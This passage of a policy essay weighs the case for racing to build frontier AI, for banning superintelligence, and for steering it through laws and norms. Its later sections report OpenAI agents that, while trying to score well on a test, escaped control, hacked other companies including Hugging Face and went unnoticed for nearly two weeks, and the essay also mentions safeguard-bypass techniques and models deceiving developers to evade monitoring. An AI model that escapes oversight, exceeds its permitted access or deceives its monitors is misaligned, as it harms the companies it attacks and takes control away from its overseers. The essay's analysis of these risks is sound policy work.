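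The harm from speeding up the field also depends on what an extra year could achieve. Amodei thinks more time would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a great deal now. If he is right, speeding up the field does far more harm now than when Anthropic was new, and the same argument could justify founding the company but not pushing the frontier forward in 2026.

The example also assumes that somebody will build the system. If governments had a 25% chance of preventing it, and the careful firm eliminated that chance by joining, then staying out would have carried a risk of 0.75 × 20% = 15%, almost the same as the risk from joining. The two risks would be equal if joining sped up development by about five weeks. So the participation argument depends heavily on the inevitability thesis, and even a modest chance of stopping AI can outweigh a large advantage in safety.

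Someone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine would tolerate more acceleration than this, because the calculation includes only the danger, not the benefit of earlier cures.

### The argument from a Chinese lead

The US government makes a similar argument about countries. At a Breitbart News event in Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He also said that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, including the American defence budget. The Straits Times suggests he was aiming partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. In November he described a new dialogue with Beijing in which the two governments would share practices for testing advanced models. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI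 race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down.

In its paper on China, Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI could remove that need. A government that controls a new model could also put it to military use within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. In one government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

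In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei has asserted the dangers of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated them. Amodei warns in his September essay that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-run drones. Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as an ability to attack power grids that the other side cannot defend.

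This is a good criticism of the September essay, which covers the danger in a couple of sentences. It is less fair to the argument as a whole, because the paper on China describes a specific gap in finding software flaws, which is the kind of gap Bauschard asks for. Neither text shows how long such an advantage would last, or that it would be enough for domination. The claim that American companies are more careful is also weaker than it was in May. Amodei writes that they are carefully preventing the risks that Chinese projects would run, but AI agents from OpenAI broke out and hacked other companies in July.

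Bauschard also finds a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that it will obey whichever state builds it. The national argument is strongest if the main danger is what governments will do with obedient AI. If the main danger is that nobody can control AI, an American lead protects Americans only if American developers are much closer to learning how to control it.

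Anthropic concedes that a close race would make companies release models faster and governments more reluctant to regulate. It proposes building a lead over China of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks tighter controls on chip exports could secure. Bauschard worries about how China would respond. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. A bigger lead could therefore ease the commercial pressure but increase the risk of war.

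### Every competitor can say the same

Chinese commentators reason in much the same way. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said in September that China was so committed to leading in AI because it would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. Bessent and Gao could each quote the other as proof that the other's country won't pause.

The pattern is the same among companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all began partly because their founders did not trust the people who were ahead. One of them may be right that it is the most careful, but the others must be wrong, so an outsider learns little from hearing a firm make the argument. The argument also sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company that put its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 40% could still justify going ahead if it put its rival's at 50%. Coxon answered that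 entering such a race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

Money makes it harder to judge one's own case. Dave Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and that the regulations the company favours would all give it an advantage. "Cannot" is too strong, given that Anthropic held back Mythos for months. Amodei responds that the costly choices far outweigh the ones on Calvin's list, although he admits that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Still, a few sacrifices cannot show that the company would give up the lead itself.

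Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh (2026) describes a bias that can arise without greed: people who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. In *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of the letter, Yang Liang (2026) writes that when OpenAI published figures on how its models were improving, people at Anthropic were readier to see a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt to cooperate, because a responsible OpenAI would have weakened Anthropic's reason for racing.

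This seems a more serious problem than Karpf's, because hiring people who care about safety does nothing to prevent it and may make it worse.

### Whether to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped to found modern AI, addressed the researchers he had trained. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) rejected both the corporate and the national version of the argument. He thinks that no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, most of the reason to build it first disappears. He wrote that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

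Bengio acknowledged that there are real reasons to stay at AI companies, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough. He is recruiting people to his nonprofit, LawZero, which has no shareholders and is also trying to build AI, but AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

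Those who stay mostly apply the participation argument to themselves. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, describes their dilemma sympathetically in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Hubinger stayed, although he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He says the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence.

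Others say they can do more from inside. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that employees at several companies have formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and that some have urged executives to pause. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks companies listen because they fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. But executives would have little to fear if nobody ever left, and Wiblin recognises in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the pressure comes from people who quit and speak out as well as from those who object and stay.

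The answer probably depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable brings the danger forward, and has to show that a replacement would have done the same work as quickly. A safety researcher speeds up AI development much less, unless the research mainly helps the company ship its next model sooner. Coxon had trained new models and Zarkesh had worked on teaching Claude to operate computers, so both had more reason to leave than Hubinger has. Benton worked on safety, but he left to join METR because he doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building.

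## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some of the people most worried about AI reject the participation argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everybody, including its makers. If they are right, a careful company gains nothing by building one before a careless company does. The fact that others might build it would then be a reason for governments to stop everyone, rather than for careful companies to join in.

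Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give some reasons for this fear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Programmers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or change them by hand to give it a particular goal. Companies have not solved even much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. The hardest problems may appear only in systems too powerful for anyone to correct.

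These are good reasons to doubt that developers could make superintelligence safe, but they do not show that everyone would die. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

### Why rivals don't simply stop

If superintelligence would kill whoever builds it, the race to build it is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by continuing to race. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote on PoliticsHome that no country could own a superintelligence and use it as a weapon, because it would threaten its builders along with everyone else. Two governments that were certain of this would gain nothing by racing and would have little need for a treaty.

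But few people in power are that certain. Suppose a government puts the risk at 10% and expects its rival to go ahead regardless. If it holds back, most of the danger remains and the rival gets the benefits, so the dilemma returns. A ban then has to bind both sides, and this becomes more necessary as the danger looks less certain.

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online chapter that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares blame much of the resistance on ignorance. They write that people who think humanity can't stop the race have failed to understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Miotti recalls in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that when Coxon resigned, he said the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They carried on anyway, which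 suggests that understanding the danger is not enough without a law.

### From a statement to a statute

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

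Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, Prince Harry and Meghan all signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Others included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list shows that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But signing required little of them, and the text leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

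Prohibitionists want governments to ban superintelligence because they do not expect shame to make AI companies stop developing it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, saw no sign that the companies could arrange this themselves and concluded that governments had to act. Someone in Hassabis's position has already accepted the moral argument, at least in part, but has no assurance that his competitors will stop too. A law could provide it. Prohibitionists would still need moral argument to persuade enough voters and legislators for the law to pass, but it would then apply even to those who were not convinced.

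Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that drafts such laws and takes them to legislators. It first worked with Sobel on an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and more than ten MPs supported it. In September 2026, three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 members of Parliament from several parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI has also given a draft to Republican and Democratic congressional offices in the United States.

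Miotti thinks that slowing down on the way to superintelligence would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. This is too strong, because a slower pace would reduce the threat if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The Statement itself allows that they may eventually succeed. His better point is that slowing down without ever stopping still leads to superintelligence, whether or not the safety research is ready.

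He wants countries to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with others, and use deterrence and control of the chip supply against anyone who refuses. He does not want a global regulator.

### The British and American bills

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model to be destroyed.

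Nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower an army, so the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, above all computing power. The largest suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers.
- Skills that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction, namely hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons.
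- Accelerants, which at first means automating AI research.

Deliberately making a model materially better at one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence and carry the same penalties. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that they meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code.

The draft goes further than Miotti's article suggests. He writes that the ban is not about AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. But a security firm would apparently commit an offence if it trained a model to break into computer networks by itself, even to find weaknesses before criminals did. So would a ministry that trained one to design dangerous weapons, because the draft also applies to the Crown.

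The draft may be too lenient on automated research. The offence covers AI that shapes the aims or methods of research without a person approving them before each important stage. A company could perhaps comply by having an employee sign off on whatever its models proposed. The draft rules out "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the dangerous skills, but has no such wording for research.

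The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. It is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills proposed by individual members very rarely pass. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, though it was exploring narrower measures.

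In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

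Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised in some form to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

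Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. They will lapse when the present Congress ends, but Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump is a serious obstacle. The day before the bill was introduced in the Senate, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." According to Common Dreams's *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed not to know that the word had a technical meaning, since he was proposing it as a better name for AI. But he also said he would not rein in the technology.

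### What people could still do

Yudkowsky and Soares think most people would hardly notice a ban. They could keep using ChatGPT, though it would change less often, and companies could keep making self-driving cars. Governments could permit more uses of AI chips if inspectors had better tools for telling harmless uses from dangerous ones.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another like it from scratch, though people could keep using it. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models trained within the limit would become more capable every year.

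Investors would notice a halt at once, though users might see little change at first. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

The American pause would be stricter in one respect. According to The Standard, companies could not even modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department was running. Taken literally, this rule would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

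### Whether anyone can define the target

A critic of Miotti argues in Persuasion that intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than weight, and that comparing machines with people is futile. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a milder version of this point from the British government, which told the House of Lords in January that people were still debating what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it.

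The objection works better against the American bill than the British one. The definition in ControlAI's British draft is based on what a system could do to a state and does not mention intelligence. Sanders and Casar have already had to change the American definition. Their 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a test that models already on sale could arguably meet. By 23 September, the wording was AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

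Legislators do not need a perfect definition of superintelligence if they can regulate something measurable that is correlated with the danger. Speed limits are useful even though no single speed separates safe drivers from dangerous ones. Training computation is the obvious candidate, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. The measure is crude, and the limit would need regular revision as methods improved, but these problems affect only where to set the limit.

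### Whether a ban comes too early

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, compares banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built one then, so nobody could have known what rules would make one safe. Engineers learned that later by building engines and studying how they failed.

Prohibitionists reply that a failed engine kills the people on one aircraft, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to study what went wrong. The reply succeeds if a first failure could be that deadly, but it doesn't show that a ban is needed now. Prohibitionists support that claim with recent incidents, such as the escape of AI agents that OpenAI disclosed in July. Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 agents took part and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While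 We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to seize power, so the incident is weak evidence that AI would want to kill anyone, but much better evidence that a leading company could not control or even watch its own systems. There was no comparable evidence about jet engines in 1920, 17 years before the first one was built.

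### Cures and growth

The critic in Persuasion also points out that a system able to design a deadly virus might design a vaccine against it, or a universal vaccine against all such threats. A ban could deprive people of these vaccines.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that has killed them. They would exempt medical AI from the ban, with oversight, as long as it stayed narrow. They are not hostile to technology in general, and believe the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. If society fears a ban would slow progress too much, they recommend speeding up progress in other fields, for instance by building more nuclear power plants.

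The exemption would preserve only some of the benefits. If the best way to cure many diseases turns out to be a system that can do any kind of research, the ban would forbid that system. A rough calculation shows how much this loss matters.

About 60 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive die each year. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of everyone living. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. If only people alive today count, a one-year ban is worth having when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year ban would have to lower it by more than 15 points.

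Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider extinction nearly certain without a ban, would easily pass either test. If only people alive today count, each percentage point of risk removed justifies a delay of 16 months, so someone who put the risk at 10% and thought a ban would remove all of it could justify about 13 years. Scher and colleagues use a 10% risk to argue for a halt that might last decades, which is hard to defend on these assumptions. Medicine would advance more slowly than the calculation assumes, which strengthens their case, and counting future generations would strengthen it far more. Bostrom once argued on that basis that cutting the risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

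### Whether it would ever end

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, objected in 2023 that a temporary halt could easily become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he recalled that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. He expected the same of AI because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. A rule requiring companies to prove safety first might therefore keep AI off the market for decades, perhaps centuries.

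Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. The estimate is surprising because Barnett later argued that AI's future was already written, though the two views are compatible.

The Statement offers a partial answer, because its signatories ask for scientific consensus rather than proof. The American bill offers none, since its ban on superintelligence is permanent and only its pause on lesser systems has conditions for ending. Prohibitionists could also argue that if researchers still can't make AI safe after 50 years, the ban was right to last that long. But this assumes that researchers could learn enough without building stronger systems, which Anthropic and LeCun both doubt. Researchers still have a great deal to learn about existing models, but it is unclear how long that work would last. If they then needed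 evidence from stronger systems, the ban could make its own conditions for ending impossible to meet.

Barnett also worries about what a long ban would require. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If governments made AI hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend alone would undo the increase in seven to ten years. Better methods might undo it faster. In computer vision, by one estimate, the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If both trends applied to advanced AI and continued under a ban, together they would cancel the price increase in about two years. Barnett thinks 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. Scher and colleagues would allow up to that much computation, so their limit would have to come down.

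As the equipment became cheaper, more people could break the law in secret. A peer in the House of Lords made a related objection, that AI research can go on more or less anywhere. Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. He grants that even a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but in 2023 he saw no solid evidence of one in how real systems behaved.

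Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training today needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so a secret project would be hard to hide. Their treaty would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This limit would not affect ordinary computer owners, and enforcing it would not require a police state. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, and a ban would presumably slow the fall in chip prices by removing the biggest customers.

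This answers the objection much better for the first years of a ban than for later decades. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that the spread of hardware and better methods could make monitoring impossible, and cite this as a reason to start soon. Restricting research is also more intrusive than counting chips, since an idea for a better training method can be sent in an email. Governments could enforce a ten-year ban mostly by monitoring data centres, but a fifty-year ban might require them to monitor people.

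## The case that rules and norms can change the direction

Governments might still be able to influence AI development even if they could not enforce a fifty-year ban. Supporters of governance think capable AI is probably coming, but they believe people can still affect which kinds arrive first and what form they take. Most want to change what is profitable, what courts will punish, and what self-respecting engineers would refuse to do, because they do not expect companies to change course out of conscience.

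### Choosing what comes first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He thought governments probably could not stop a lucrative technology permanently but could influence what arrived before it. Suppose an AI system for attacking computer networks and another for repairing them will both exist by 2030. Networks will be much safer if the repair system arrives a year before the attack system than if it arrives a year after.

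Drago's main example is renewable energy, which benefited from a learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled, so after six doublings a panel costs about a quarter of its original price (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Governments therefore needed to subsidize renewables for only a few decades, until ordinary buyers took over. By contrast, a rule that makes people use an inferior product has to last as long as the better one is available.

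### Assisting workers or replacing them

Drago wants people to do the same for augmentative AI, which helps someone complete a task instead of replacing them. He imagines models that learn one person's knowledge and work only for that person, and cheap models that people run on their own computers. He argues that such products would have far more potential customers than systems sold to employers, and that consumers try new products faster than companies do, so the makers would learn faster.

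When he wrote in 2025, assistive tools were already useful, while AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, often failed. Agents have since improved so much that assistive tools have lost most of the head start he was counting on, at least in programming.

In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, explains why the choice might matter even if everybody received a generous income. He argues that welfare and democracy rest partly on the rich needing other people's work. If that need disappeared, he expects that habit would sustain these institutions for some time, but that they would then slowly decline, and people without bargaining power could not reverse it. He wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt. But he doubts that anyone can steer research away from replacing workers if replacement is much more efficient, because the attempt would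 meet the same domestic and foreign pressures as a ban.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more hopeful. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that the direction of innovation is a social choice. Employers can use new machines to replace workers or to give them new and more valuable tasks. Their choice depends on who has power and whose vision of the future is persuasive. One of their examples is the American tax system, which they say taxes labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at less than 5%.

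Suppose a worker and a program can do the same job, and that before tax the worker costs $100 and the program $110. If tax adds 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the program, the worker costs $125 and the program $115.50, so the company buys the program even though it is less efficient. Equal tax rates would save the job in this case, but not if the program cost $20 before tax.

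Acemoglu and Johnson show convincingly that past societies could have used machines differently. But their remedy needs a supply of new tasks that people do better than machines, and a system that can learn any new task as quickly as people do would end that supply. This seems to be the main limit on their argument. Policy can do the most while AI is still good at some tasks and poor at others, which is a reason to act early.

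### How a norm comes to bind

Taxes and subsidies depend on government support. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such support can spread. At first a few advocates try to persuade governments that some practice is unacceptable. If enough governments agree, often about a third of them, the norm reaches a tipping point. Others then join even without being convinced, because they want to look respectable. Finally the norm becomes a habit. Few people now debate whether women should vote, and many regard the taboo on using nuclear weapons as similarly settled.

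Finnemore and Sikkink's example of a tipping point is the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They add that some states matter more than others, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, but it still did a great deal of good because every country that gave up mines made its own fields safer. If the United States and China stayed out of a similar treaty on frontier AI, two-thirds of the world's governments could sign it without affecting any large training run.

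The companies are a more promising place for a norm to spread because there are so few of them. A norm among engineers can also become enforceable, as happened with steam boilers, which often exploded in nineteenth-century America. In 1866 businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which made inspection a condition of coverage. Half a century later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building boilers, and states and cities wrote it into law.

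Technical standards also affect liability. A court deciding whether a company was negligent asks what a careful company would have done, and a published standard helps answer that. Insurers can then charge careless firms more. This works best for accidents frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. An insurer cannot cover a disaster that would bankrupt it or kill its customers.

Governments can also write a norm into their purchasing rules. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. A company would have to train its models on one of them to win the federal contracts that required it. Companies could refuse, but Frazier thinks few would give up the business. A government could easily misuse the same power to punish a company for disagreeing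 with it. The Trump administration tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a defence contract.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks from such models. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase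 Begins* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic were also asked about incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. A developer selling in Europe now has to answer questions it could previously have ignored, and keep evidence of its safety work that will satisfy a regulator.

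Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models on the market, which would leave out models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. This reading is sensible if the aim is to protect victims, but it lets the regulator act only after the escape.

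California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. They must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

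The leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to publish one and then not follow it. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Companies must also report incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

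In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that American state laws on AI generally require reports and assessments without giving anyone the power to halt a system. He examined 40 laws and other instruments from several countries, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. In June, the American law firm Pillsbury noted bipartisan draft legislation in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so even the present duties may not last.

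### The American order and the delay of GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and the two jointly choose which trusted partners get it next. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing models.

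Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute fixes. This is differential technological development in practice, because network defenders get to use a powerful model before criminals do.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further and barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block that workaround.

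Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released a limited preview on 26 June. It strengthened its safeguards and sent technical experts to Washington, while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. The administration cleared the model on 8 July, and OpenAI released it widely the next day.

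OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements, but the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no request is really voluntary two weeks after the government has forced a competitor's products off the market. That is probably right, although OpenAI had been sharing models with government testers under a 2024 agreement and might have complied anyway.

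The episode counts against the view that competition makes every delay impossible. OpenAI, one of the leading companies, held back a finished product because officials asked it to, while the administration was insisting that America must stay ahead of China. But the company had already trained the model, and 13 days is a short time to repair software that the model might help someone attack. The delay changed who got GPT-5.6 first and how well protected the model was, but there is no sign that it changed what OpenAI built next.

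Secrecy also makes the American arrangement hard to judge. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a company had to wait because its model was dangerous or because the president disliked its management. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic has likewise accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a fair process set out in statute.

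### Letting citizens set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

She starts from the claim that the AI race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after one too. Invented payoffs show how this works for two AI developers:

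| Your payoff | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down gives you an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. So the developers can slow down without a world government coercing them if each has good evidence that the other is holding back. Landemore thinks this requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if a company invited them and they apply that company's own risk thresholds.

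This argument depends on racing alone being worth 3 in the table. If it were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Landemore assumes that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks a lead in AI would secure lasting military dominance will disagree, and an assembly could help only by changing that person's mind.

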